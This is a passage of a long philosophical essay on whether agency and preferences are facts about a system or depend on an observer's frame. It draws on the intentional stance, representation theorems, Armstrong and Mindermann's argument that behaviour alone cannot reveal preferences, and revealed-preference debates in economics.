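The examples show only that an observer has to make choices, and that different choices sometimes lead to different answers. But a rock might have a goal in one frame and adapt in another, yet fail at least one condition for agency in every plausible frame. All reasonable observers would then agree that it isn't an agent.

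The examples also don't show that the choices are arbitrary. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that people might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain. If that is a good principle, choosing a frame that predicts badly is a mistake.

### How finely to describe a goal

A tennis player may want to win her match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time. However we describe a goal, we can add a condition to get a slightly different one, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which of the two a system is pursuing. The mouse that runs to the cheese presents the same problem, in their view. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system, but they accept that such measures can still be useful if people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

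We can tell some of these goals apart. Suppose the player has won the first set of a best-of-three match and is losing the second 5–0. If she only wants to win the match, she may save her energy for the third set. If she wants to win in straight sets, she will keep fighting. We can always invent more specific goals that no match would distinguish, but they all include winning, and none fits a player who has taken a bribe to lose. So we can be unsure of her exact goal and still be right that she is trying to win.

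How well a model fits depends on the system as well as the model, so if the same model fits one system and not another, the systems must differ. Using the same goal for both mice, MacDermott and colleagues' formula gave a high score to the one that always went to the cheese and zero to the one that ignored it, so the difference in scores came from the mice.

### Counting exceptions

*What do people mean when they say that something will become more…*, a LessWrong post, asks how one thing could be closer to a utility maximiser than another, given that almost anything maximises some utility function. One commenter replied that "utility maximizer" exists in the map, not the territory. Some things are easy to model as pursuing an outcome that we can describe briefly. We can model the chess program Stockfish, for example, as trying to win. We can model a weaker player by adding a number for skill,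 and a doctor who tries to cure her patients by adding limits on what she knows.

The commenter doesn't count these limits as irrationality. On this account, a system is irrational under a model to the extent that the model needs exceptions to cover the system's behaviour. For example, some programs play the board game Go better than any human, except that they act as if cyclic patterns of stones were unbeatable.

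Observers with different abilities use different models, so they may disagree. A person might look like a perfect maximiser to somebody much less intelligent, who couldn't model her any other way, but not to somebody far more intelligent. The commenter thinks that people can usually talk about irrationality without mentioning an observer because their abilities, and therefore their models, are similar.

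This kind of disagreement doesn't make irrationality a matter of opinion. Suppose a chess player never exchanges a knight for a bishop, even when the exchange would win the game. A beginner who watches her sees only that she plays to win. A grandmaster notices the refusals and predicts the next one. The grandmaster's description is more accurate, because the beginner has missed something about how she plays. The beginner's description is still sensible given what he knows, like the 50% for the covered coin.

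The number of exceptions also depends on how we list the outcomes. Another commenter had a bowl of cherries, plums and oranges, and tended to avoid whichever fruit they had eaten most recently. Describing the commenter as liking variety avoids the constant exceptions that a fixed ranking of fruit would need. We can test this description by adding pears and seeing whether the commenter also tends to avoid them after eating one.

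The first commenter added, as a caveat, that to call one agent more rational than another in general is to claim that our models reflect some aspect of reality. The more rational agent would be the one that looks more rational under a wide variety of accurate, simple models. Agreement among these models is good evidence about the agent if they could easily have disagreed, but weaker evidence if they all share an assumption, such as the same list of outcomes.

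### The comparison with velocity

A passenger on a train can be travelling at 100 km/h relative to the platform and not moving relative to her seat. Both figures are facts, though neither is her one true velocity. The philosopher Paul Boghossian describes a similar discovery about time in *Three Kinds of Relativism*. Before Einstein, people thought simultaneity was a relation between two events. It turned out to be a relation between two events and a reference frame. Given a frame, there is a fact about whether the events were simultaneous.

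Something can therefore depend on a reference frame and still belong to the territory, but this doesn't show that agency belongs there. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0410 Einstein for Everyone* warns against applying conclusions from relativity theory to other subjects just because both use the same word.

Boghossian gives an example where the comparison fails. "Slavery is wrong relative to this moral code" is only a remark about what the code implies, and people who disagree about slavery could all accept it. "The thermostat is an agent relative to this frame" would be similarly uninformative if the frame included a rule that thermostats count as agents. But if an observer specifies only a boundary, some variables and a test, she still has to run the test, and the result may surprise her.

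Boghossian also requires that no frame be factually privileged over the others. Velocity meets this requirement only among "inertial" frames, where a body with no forces acting on it moves in a straight line at a constant speed. From a merry-go-round, by contrast, the trees seem to move in circles although nothing is pulling them. The laws of motion take their simple form only in inertial frames, so physicists have a better reason than taste for preferring them.

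According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Space and Time*, observers in different inertial frames also agree about forces, masses and accelerations in Newton's physics. When a car beside the track brakes, someone on the platform and a passenger on a steadily moving train agree about how quickly the car's velocity is changing. Each can also convert the other's measurement of the car's velocity into their own by adding or subtracting the train's speed.

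Newton used this agreement to improve astronomers' old question of whether the Earth or the Sun was at rest in the centre of the universe. He realised that no experiment could show whether the solar system as a whole was moving, so he asked instead which body was closest to the system's centre of gravity. The answer is the Sun, however the whole system is moving. In the same way, "Is it an agent?" may be a less useful question than "Which changes does its behaviour adjust to?"

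### Better and worse frames

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde hold in *Defining Agency* (2009) that a genuine agent defines its own boundary and its own goals. Abel and colleagues drew their conditions mainly from this paper. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them, whereas a living cell makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Some conditions keep the cell going and others destroy it, so things can go well or badly for it even if nobody is watching. Horibe and Suzuki, in *Agency at the Interface* (2025), also look for agency in a system's own organisation rather than in an observer's interpretation.

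Barandiaran and colleagues argue that observers can't be the source of every agent's boundary. An observer is an agent too, so a second observer would have to draw her boundary, a third would have to draw the second's, and so on. This is a good objection to the idea that observers bring agents into existence. But Abel and colleagues need only the weaker claim that someone who wants to check for agency has to choose what to examine.

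Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a cat that moves her kitten closer to keep it warm. They say the kitten isn't acting as an agent, because its mother does the moving. Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, replies that if we draw the boundary around the whole family, the movement comes from inside the system. He concludes that agency depends on how an observer frames the situation, though he admits that the cats may be a poor candidate for a single system. But both answers can be true, because one is about the kitten and the other is about the family, just as a suitcase can weigh 3 kg empty and 15 kg packed without weight being a matter of interpretation.

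Some boundaries also work better than others. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) describes a gas in a box with two chambers. An imaginary demon opens a door between them whenever a molecule approaches from the right, and keeps it shut when one approaches from the left. Eventually all the gas is on the left. An observer who ignores the demon can make accurate predictions by saying that the gas wants to shrink. If she includes the demon in the system, the apparent goal disappears, because the demon's memory still holds a record of where each molecule started.

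Samengo concludes that purposeful agents don't exist in themselves and that observers construct them. But in her own example, a demon makes a gas shrink and takes weekends off. On Saturday, "the gas wants to shrink" gives the wrong prediction, while a description that includes the demon and its working hours is right all week. The observer can draw the boundary anywhere, but she can't choose whether her predictions succeed. Samengo herself says that agency depends on both observers and the world.

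In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) tested whether it helps to draw an agent's boundary around a whole country. They simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much their own country should pollute. Then they changed how much the citizens gained from pollution, as a tax might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay the same. The table shows the average error, summed over the five countries.

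| How each country decides | Countries as agents | No change |
|---|---|---|
| A system that charges voters for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents removed about 95% of the error under the first system and 89% under the second, but made the predictions worse under the third. The researchers used the same kind of model each time, so the differences presumably come mostly from how the countries make decisions. Some of the error under the third system is unavoidable, since nobody can predict which citizen the lottery will pick, but assuming no change would still have given better predictions.

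Jørgensen and colleagues also show how descriptions that draw an agent's boundaries differently can be compatible. Some learning programs consist of an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is built to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic is built to predict accurately, so neither aims directly at the reward. They proved that, in a simple one-step case, the pair can also be correctly modelled as a single agent that maximises the reward, using an explicit translation from the detailed model to the simpler one. Such translations could partly do for agency what adding the train's speed does for velocity, though nobody has found one that covers every reasonable frame.

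### What observers can agree on

If an electrician rewires a light switch from its lamp to a doorbell, the switch will still close the circuit whenever the lever is up. But a person who wants light will give up on that switch after a few tries and look for another lamp. This difference exists no matter how observers describe it.

| What the observer changes | Light switch | Person who wants light |
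|---|---|---|
| The boundary | Adjusts to the new wiring only if the system includes people | Adjusts whether or not the torch in her hand counts as part of her |
| The description of the goal | No goal improves on the plain rule | Finer goals differ, but most predict that she will look for another lamp |
| What counts as adapting | Adapts if any change in output counts, but not if its rule has to change | Adapts by either standard |
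| The observer's ability | The plain rule is enough for almost anyone | A stronger observer may notice more exceptions |

Jørgensen and colleagues proved a theorem that supports the first row for the switch. If every part of a system follows a rule that stays the same whatever else changes, then grouping the parts can't produce an agent whose behaviour responds to such changes, as long as the grouped description doesn't merge different inputs. The lever, spring and contacts of a light switch all follow fixed rules of this kind, so the switch is an agent only in the trivial sense in which anything maximises a constant.

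Someone can still call the switch an agent by adopting a permissive enough frame, but she would then have to call almost everything an agent and find another word for what the person does and the switch doesn't. Nozick's Martians might have no word for wanting, but they would also calculate that the person will look for another lamp.

Whether the thermostat is an agent does vary between reasonable frames. It responds to the temperature of the room, but not to a change in what the heater does. Whether this is enough to make it an agent may be like whether a man of 178 cm is tall, which depends on the standard even though his height doesn't.

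Observers may also disagree about what the person wants. One may say she wants light and another that she wants to find her keys, yet both may correctly predict everything she does that evening.

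## Different preferences that fit the same behaviour

If one observer thinks a woman wants light and another thinks she wants to find her keys, they can probably settle the matter by watching her for a few more evenings, because the two wants will eventually lead to different behaviour. Some disagreements about what a person wants are harder to settle, because the rival accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation.

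Savage's theorem rules out such disagreements only among descriptions that use the expected-utility formula and give each outcome the same utility in all circumstances. Among those descriptions, preferences that meet the theorem's conditions fix both the probabilities and, apart from their zero and unit, the utilities. Descriptions of other forms can fit the same preferences with different beliefs or utilities, so someone's choices alone don't reveal what she believes and wants. Philosophers call results like Savage's and von Neumann and Morgenstern's "representation theorems" because they specify when numbers can represent a set of preferences.

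### A new scale or a different mind

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, gave an example in which the beliefs break the laws of probability. Suppose the umbrella walker's degrees of belief run from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain:

b(event) = 9 × probability of the event + 1

When the chance of rain is 0.6, her belief in rain is 6.4 and her belief in no rain is 4.6. These add up to 11, whereas probabilities would add up to the value for certainty, which is 10. She also values acts by an unusual rule, multiplying her belief in each event by the utility of the outcome and then subtracting that utility once.

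| | Rain (6.4) | No rain (4.6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6.4 × 5 − 5 = 27 | 4.6 × 5 − 5 = 18 | 45 |
| Leave it | 6.4 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 4.6 × 10 − 10 = 36 | 36 |

The totals are nine times the expected utilities of 5 and 4 we found before. Every other act's total is also nine times its expected utility, so she makes the same choices as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

Zynda suggested that only the features shared by all such belief functions are real. The functions assign different numbers to events but rank them in the same order of likelihood, so on this view a degree of belief is little more than a place in that order. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that this leaves out too much. We could no longer say that an agent thinks rain much more likely than snow, or that she is more confident of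 rain than her neighbour is. The sizes of the gaps between degrees of belief also seem to affect what people do. Someone offered a prize for betting correctly can choose at once between "2 + 2 = 4" and "George W. Bush is an alien", but may hesitate between "George W. Bush is an alien" and "Dick Cheney is an alien".

A more recent paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, defends the realist view that degrees of belief are psychological states that help to cause preferences. It treats Zynda's example as a change of notation. When we lay two planks end to end, we add their lengths in metres. If we instead wrote 1 metre as 10, 2 metres as 100 and 3 metres as 1,000, we would have to multiply. Hooke's law, which relates the force on a spring to how far it stretches, would need a new formula, but springs would behave as before, and a 2-metre plank would still be twice as long as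 a 1-metre one. Similarly, a belief of 6.4 under the unusual rule can be the same state of mind as a probability of 0.6 under the ordinary one, and such states can have more structure than a ranking from weakest to strongest.

This seems right about Zynda's example, but the same paper describes a rival that no change of notation can remove. It lets the utility of an outcome depend on the circumstances. Here is a version for the umbrella walker:

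| | Original walker | Rival walker |
|---|---|---|
| Her probability of rain | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dry with an umbrella, when it rains | 5 | 15 |
| Dry with an umbrella, when it doesn't | 5 | 2.5 |
| Wet | 0 | 0 |
| Dry with her hands free | 10 | 5 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 5 | 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4 |

The rival walker thinks rain unlikely, but cares a great deal about being dry if it comes. If her odds of rain are always a sixth of the original walker's, the two will make the same choice every day. Yet they disagree about the weather, and their utilities differ by more than scale, because no change of scale can turn the same 5 into both 15 and 2.5. We could measure the original walker's utilities from her choices only because we assumed that she believed the forecast.

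We could tell which walker she is by asking her how likely rain is. But someone who holds that beliefs and utilities are only summaries of choices can't say that her answer would reveal anything beyond her choices, and has to treat the two walkers as the same.

### Holmes after the blow

Meacham and Weisberg object that a representation theorem shows that somebody's preferences match those of a possible expected-utility maximiser, but leaves open whether she is one. They compare this to a cash machine, which can be represented as a human bank teller who never tires even though it isn't one.

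Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty without changing his dispositions to choose. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still chooses the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow. Meacham and Weisberg answer the objection that nobody could be in this state, since desires have to show up in choices, by saying that this is a further claim about psychology, which the theorem doesn't supply.

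If we define "utilities" as whatever numbers the theorem yields, the claim is true by definition, but anyone whose choices break the theorem's conditions has no utilities. The experiments with gambles suggest that this includes most people. Many of us would cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We would still like to say what such people want.

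### Aims and competence

The original walker, the rival walker and Zynda's believer all choose well by their own standards. Real people make mistakes, so many more rival accounts can fit their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using a reward function, which assigns numbers to what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

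Here are three ways to split the walker's behaviour when the chance of rain is 0.6:

| Planner | Dry with umbrella | Wet | Dry, hands free | Value of taking it | Value of leaving it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest value | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Takes it |
| Picks the lowest value | −5 | 0 | −10 | −5 | −4 | Takes it |
| Takes it if rain is likelier than not, whatever the values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Takes it |

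In the first row, she is rational and likes being dry. In the second, she hates being dry but consistently acts against that preference, so she stays dry. In the third, she doesn't care about anything and follows a rule. All three accounts also predict the same behaviour at every other chance of rain.

A friend can use any row to predict whether she will bring an umbrella, but needs to know which row is correct to do her a favour. If the first is correct, the friend should give her a lift in the rain. If the second is correct, the friend should leave her to get soaked, and if the third is correct, it makes no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits her behaviour, given a suitable planner. They also apply a theorem about helpers who don't know which reward to pursue. Whatever such a helper does, there is some reward for which the result falls short of the best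 possible by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Changing the consequences of her actions, as in the test with the mouse on ice, doesn't help either, because a mouse that hates cheese and always picks the worst option would make all the same adjustments as a mouse that loves cheese.

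### Why simplicity doesn't decide

The second and third rows look absurd, and the obvious complaint is that they are needlessly complicated. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and a reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them.

In every pair, running the planner on the reward gives the walker's behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The pair in the third row consists of that program and a zero, so it is about as short as a pair can be. The same is true of a planner that picks the best act, paired with a reward built from acts, like the twitching robot's. The second row adds only two minus signs to the first, so it will be about as simple as the sensible account, whatever that turns out to be.

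Program lengths depend on the programming language, but designing a language in which the sensible pair is a single character would require already knowing which pair is sensible. Ordinary languages can all add a zero or a minus sign with little extra code. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, because the third row's program runs about as fast as any program for her behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally long wouldn't rule out empty pairs, because one could use a rule with no reward in half of all situations and a reward built from acts in the other half.

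Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their preferences would need the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky asked about Allais's gambles in 1974, their participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

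We may still learn more from simplicity than this suggests. The shortest program for the woman who walks home from work probably contains a street map, her address and a route-finder. The third kind of pair then contains them too, stored in the planner beside a reward of zero. An observer who looked for the shortest description would find her destination either way, but he couldn't use simplicity to decide whether to call it something she wants.

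### Assumptions that would help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about rewards and planners, which they can't get from observation alone. The following three would exclude the pairs discussed so far:

- Rewards depend on outcomes, and an act has no reward just for being the act she performs.
- What she does depends on what she wants, so she would carry the umbrella less often if she minded getting wet less.
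- People are better than chance at getting what they want.

Hardly anyone would deny these weak assumptions about the walker, but they don't settle every case. Suppose a man says he is trying to lose weight but eats cake every afternoon. He may want the cake more than he wants to lose weight, or he may want to lose weight more but keep giving in to temptation. Both accounts satisfy all three assumptions.

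Machine learning researchers often infer preferences by assuming that people choose well apart from random errors. They would conclude that this man wants the cake, because they would count a mistake he makes every day as a preference. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman instead allowed for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred a person's biases and preferences together. If the man also takes a longer route home to avoid the bakery, such a model can explain both the detour and the cake, but only because somebody has already decided that giving in to temptation is a bias and not a change of mind.

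Another way to narrow down a person's preferences is to look at how they reach a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds a pair of tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She might want his money, or she might be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win.

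Suppose Alice works out from the cards that she will probably win, and calls if her chance of winning is above a half. Then she wants the money. Suppose instead she judges from Bob's manner that she will probably lose, and calls if her chance of winning is below a half. Then she wants him to win. Both procedures lead to the same call, but someone who could read the procedure she used could tell what she wanted, provided that the part labelled "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning. We might trust the programmer's labels in a computer program, but nothing in a brain is labelled.

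### Ball counters and urns

Biehl and Virgo's test, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, deals directly with the problem of labels. An interpretation, in their sense, assigns a belief to each of a system's inner states, and adds a model of the hidden facts and a goal. It is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever an input changes the inner state, the new state stands for the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the old belief and that input.
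- In every state, the system does what would best serve the goal if the belief were true.

For example, imagine a device that counts coloured balls. Its counter starts at 0, goes up by one when it detects a red ball and down by one when it detects a blue ball. It shows a red light when the count is positive and a blue light when it is negative. We can interpret the device as guessing the contents of an urn that is either two-thirds red or two-thirds blue. Each red ball should double the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each blue ball should halve them, so a count of 3 stands for odds of 8 to 1. If the device's goal is to identify the urn correctly, both conditions hold.

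But they also hold if we say the urn is either three-quarters red or three-quarters blue, in which case a count of 3 stands for odds of 27 to 1. And they hold if we say the device believes its sensor swaps the colours and wants to name the urn wrongly. A count of 3 then means that the urn is probably blue, and the red light is the wrong answer the device wants to give. This third interpretation is similar to the walker who hates being dry, and knowing exactly how the device works doesn't rule it out.

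The conditions exclude some interpretations. A device that remembered only the last ball couldn't be gathering evidence about a single urn, because it would be in the same state after red, red, blue as after one blue ball, and Bayes' rule gives different odds in the two cases. But the beliefs only need to be consistent with each other, not true. The ball counter meets the conditions even if someone is rolling balls past it in a room without any urns.

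McGregor and colleagues look only at what a system does, which leaves even more freedom in how to interpret it. In their framework, every system has at least one interpretation, possibly a trivial one, and most have many. They point out that the interpretations in classical representation theorems differ only by simple changes of scale, whereas theirs can differ in kind, because the observer chooses the system's goal and its picture of the world together.

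McGregor and colleagues proved that if a system has unlimited memory and other resources and needs to succeed only once, we can always attribute to it beliefs that assume it hasn't succeeded yet, even when it may have. An observer can therefore easily misread a belief. Suppose a woman needs one plumber to come today. She has left a message with one and is 90% sure that he will come, but she rings a second plumber anyway. The second call matters only if the first plumber isn't coming, so she plans it as if he weren't. Someone watching her might reasonably conclude that she expected him not to come.

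The goals that fit a system's behaviour also depend on what limits we assume it has. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, discuss a driver who wants the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best policy is to turn off at random. If we assumed he had a normal memory, we might think he didn't care where he went, because random turning couldn't be the single best way for a driver with a normal memory to pursue any goal.

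### How people settle the question

In everyday life, people quickly ascribe wants to each other and mostly agree. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the viewers to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely as moving shapes. Nearly all the others described people, and many told a story in which the large triangle bullied the other two. The shapes had no wants, so people can agree about wants that don't exist.

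Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people work out others' goals by inverse planning. On this account, we have a rough idea of how someone with a given goal would act, and we use Bayes' rule to work back from her actions to her goal. They showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with several possible goals and asked how likely each goal was. In their model, the figure usually moved efficiently but sometimes made mistakes. The predictions of the version in which it could also change goals on the way had a correlation above 0.9 with the average ratings.

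Inferring a person's goal from her behaviour depends heavily on assuming that she pursues it efficiently. Suppose a woman is standing between a café and a library, and we think each is equally likely to be her goal. If people step towards their goal 80% of the time, one step towards the café makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the café, and three steps make them 64 to 1. But suppose we thought she was equally likely to be a backwards person, who steps away from her goal 80% of the time. Each step towards the café would then be equally good evidence that she was backwards and wanted the library, so the odds would stay even however long we watched. If we thought one person in a thousand was backwards, our confidence that she wanted the café could approach but never reach 99.9%.

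Baker and colleagues' results suggest that people make something like the assumption of efficiency without noticing it, and Armstrong thinks we are built to. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he writes that "agent has preferences" is an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. He distinguishes this stance, which is for finding out what people want so that somebody can give it to them, from Dennett's, which is for predicting. His result with Mindermann shows that we can predict people well without finding out what they want.

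Armstrong's explanation for why the two usually seem to go together is that evolution gave us an "empathy machine", which predicts other people by treating them as similar to ourselves. Our own goals, our sense of what counts as a mistake, and our expectations of others all developed together, so the preferences that feel natural to us are also the ones we can most easily use to predict people. An outsider without this machinery might find those preferences very complicated. Similarly, "Thor is angry" sounds simpler than the theory of electricity only to someone whose brain already understands anger. Armstrong says that a superintelligent machine could predict us perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that we are fully rational.

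A commenter, Veedrac, replied that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. He compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher or lower numbers (Anders Celsius's original scale put boiling at 0 and freezing at 100). We can't use simplicity to decide which way a scale should run, but some things are still hotter than others. Veedrac thinks Armstrong has shown only that the numbers are arbitrary. Armstrong answered that an outside observer would find no specific set of preferences in us, but that this doesn't trouble him, because we can define our preferences well enough using our own empathy and reflection.

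Veedrac has the stronger argument where feelings are involved. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is about what observers can infer from behaviour, and happiness and agony differ in more than behaviour. Their own poker example also suggests that there can be a fact about what Alice wants that her call doesn't reveal. But Veedrac's example is an easy case, and feelings help much less in working out what the man who eats the cake wants, since he both enjoys it and regrets it.

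### Compared with the rest of science

Any body of evidence fits more than one theory. Scientists routinely handle this by looking for an experiment for which the theories predict different results. If there isn't one, they choose the simpler theory or treat the difference as notation. For someone who wants only predictions, the problem is no worse for preferences than for anything else. All the walker's planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour, so that person can use whichever pair is easiest to work with.

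Physics has a close parallel to the reversed pair. Newton's second law says that force equals mass times acceleration, so reversing the sign of every force and every mass would leave the predicted accelerations unchanged. This causes no trouble because physicists would keep the two changes together. But we often want to use preferences without the planner. Someone who buys the walker a birthday present, or votes on her behalf, relies on her preferences but does the choosing himself. If he has their sign wrong, there is no reversed planner to cancel the error.

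When behaviour is the only evidence of preferences, underdetermination is worse than usual, because neither further observation nor simplicity can help. It is less severe if we may also consider what people feel, what they say and how their brains reach decisions. These sources need interpreting too, and the ball counter shows that even a fully described mechanism can be interpreted in several ways. But scientists are used to combining imperfect sources. The walker complains about being wet, shivers and runs for shelter, and only a strange theory could reconcile all of this with her loving the rain.

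Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's principle that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is. The comparison suits the man with the cake much better than the walker, whose dislike of getting wet seems to be an ordinary fact about her. We might learn everything about his craving, his resolution to lose weight and how they compete in his brain, and still disagree about which of them is what he really wants. Part of that disagreement is about which desire should prevail, and no experiment on him could settle that.

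## As-if preferences and preferences in the head

Many economists would say they don't need to know what the man with the cake really wants, because their job is only to predict what he will buy. Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this attitude in 1953. He argued for judging a theory by whether it predicts accurately enough for our purposes, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

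One of his examples was a tree. Suppose we predict where its leaves will grow by assuming that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, knows the physics of light and can move at once to any free position. The predictions are mostly right. For example, leaves are usually denser on the south side, but less so if something shades that side. Leaves grow better in sunlight, so the tree ends up looking as if they had chosen their places, even though they know no physics.

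Friedman and Savage had earlier given the example of an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots by assuming that he knows the equations of motion, judges every angle accurately and calculates in an instant. We can be confident in the prediction without believing that he does any of this, because he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't reach much the same results by some method. Friedman thought that firms maximise their returns in the same sense. A firm whose decisions stray too far from the profitable ones tends to go out of business, whether its managers calculate, follow habits or guess.

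Economists call a preference-maximising model "as-if" when the person using it claims only that people's behaviour fits the model, not that the process it describes takes place.

### When conditions change

The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's advice to buying a used car after a test drive without looking under the bonnet. If the car will only make trips like the test drive, the drive is enough to judge it by. But a mechanic who looks at the engine may notice a worn part that will fail on the first long hill.

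The leaf model would fail in a similar way. If someone put up a high fence beside the tree in July, leaves that could move at once would be in sunnier positions by evening. Real leaves stay where they are, and the tree fills out on its sunnier side only as new ones grow.

Friedman accepted that every theory works only in some conditions. The formula for falling bodies, which leaves out air resistance, is accurate for a ball dropped from a roof but very inaccurate for a feather. He thought we find out where a theory works by testing it, not by examining its assumptions. But someone who understands air resistance can predict that the formula will fail for a feather before dropping one.

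Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses a similar problem with a person, using an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days because she likes the taste, but tea before an important meeting because she wants to stay calm. Someone who has watched her only on ordinary days will give coffee a higher utility than tea. Those utilities fit everything the observer has seen, but they wrongly predict that she will drink coffee before a meeting. Asking her why she drinks coffee might not help, since she would probably just mention the taste. To predict her choice correctly, the observer has to find the part of her decision process that matters before a meeting.

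As-if models survive many changes. The billiard player will soon adjust to a table with faster cloth, so the equations will still predict his shots. The leaves will adjust to the fence over a season but not over an afternoon. Whether a model keeps working therefore depends on how the real process responds to the change, and we can't learn that from the model's past success. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, quote the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who accepts Friedman's argument when the aim is to predict a limited range of behaviour fixed in advance. For uses that nobody has thought of yet, Wakker prefers models whose parts correspond to real psychological processes.

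### Are preferences just choices?

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer go further than Friedman. As Dietrich and List summarise their view, only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory, and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. Their best argument is that economic models don't describe the brain, so facts about the brain can't contradict them. If a model implies that people save more when interest rates rise, we test it by looking at their savings. Gul and Pesendorfer don't reject psychology altogether. According to a passage quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), economists commonly take inspiration from psychology and respond to experiments that challenge their assumptions about behaviour.

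Dietrich and List reply that the evidence for a theory is different from its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. The range of evidence can also grow, as it did when people invented microscopes. Even if economists had only ever looked at choices, that would be no reason to ignore what people say about their choices. Sen's polite guest might take the smaller apple because he cares about his host, or because he wants the other guests to think well of him. If he would take the same apple either way, his choice doesn't reveal his reason. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that the two reasons would lead to different choices when nobody is looking. That is often true, but an economist would need some idea of the possible reasons to know to test that case.

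Beliefs cause more trouble for the view. In *Preferences*, Guala describes two men who go to the same restaurant, Pizza Bella Napoli. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed tonight. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli and thinks both are open. They make the same choice with opposite preferences. We could define Tony's preference as what he would choose if he believed both restaurants were open, but then we need to know what he believes, and beliefs are the sort of hidden state this approach was supposed to avoid.

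Hausman takes preferences to be mental rankings. On his account, to prefer one option to another is to judge it better after considering everything that seems relevant. Tony's ranking and his belief together explain where he eats, and if he learned that Vesuvio was open, we would expect him to go there. Hausman's account also makes it informative to say that somebody chose a dish because she preferred it, which would mean only that she chose it because she chose it if her preference were just her choice.

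Thoma objected to this view with the example of a woman who thinks "I like coffee" and makes some. The woman doesn't seem to judge whether she prefers coffee on an ordinary day to tea before a meeting, although economists need preferences that detailed to describe her choices consistently. Thoma thinks that people seldom form such judgements, and that economists should treat preferences as patterns in choice. She makes an exception for beliefs. An economist may use the woman's beliefs to decide how finely to divide her options, and should include a feature in an option's description whenever believing the option has it would change her choice. "Coffee before a meeting" is then a separate option for this woman, but not for someone who would choose the same drink with or without a meeting.

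Thoma sees several advantages in this. Economists can apply the same theory to agents who decide in very different ways, without waiting for psychologists to agree. Beck replies that a mental account can have the same advantages if it defines a preference by what it does. The woman's preference could be the whole process that leads her to coffee on some days and tea on others, even if she is never aware of all of it. He also argues that the features that change her choices are the ones she cares about, so Thoma's account still relies on her motives but calls them something else. This shows that both accounts need the same information, but it doesn't show which is right, because Thoma could say that we learn which features matter by watching what the woman chooses.

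One objection to identifying preferences with patterns of choice is that a pattern can't cause the choices that make it up. Guala (2012), in *Are preferences for real?*, thought that economists who identified preferences with behaviour would have to accept this consequence. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that they don't have to, and that preferences defined this way can explain behaviour well when many different underlying processes could produce the same pattern.

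### The same preference from different causes

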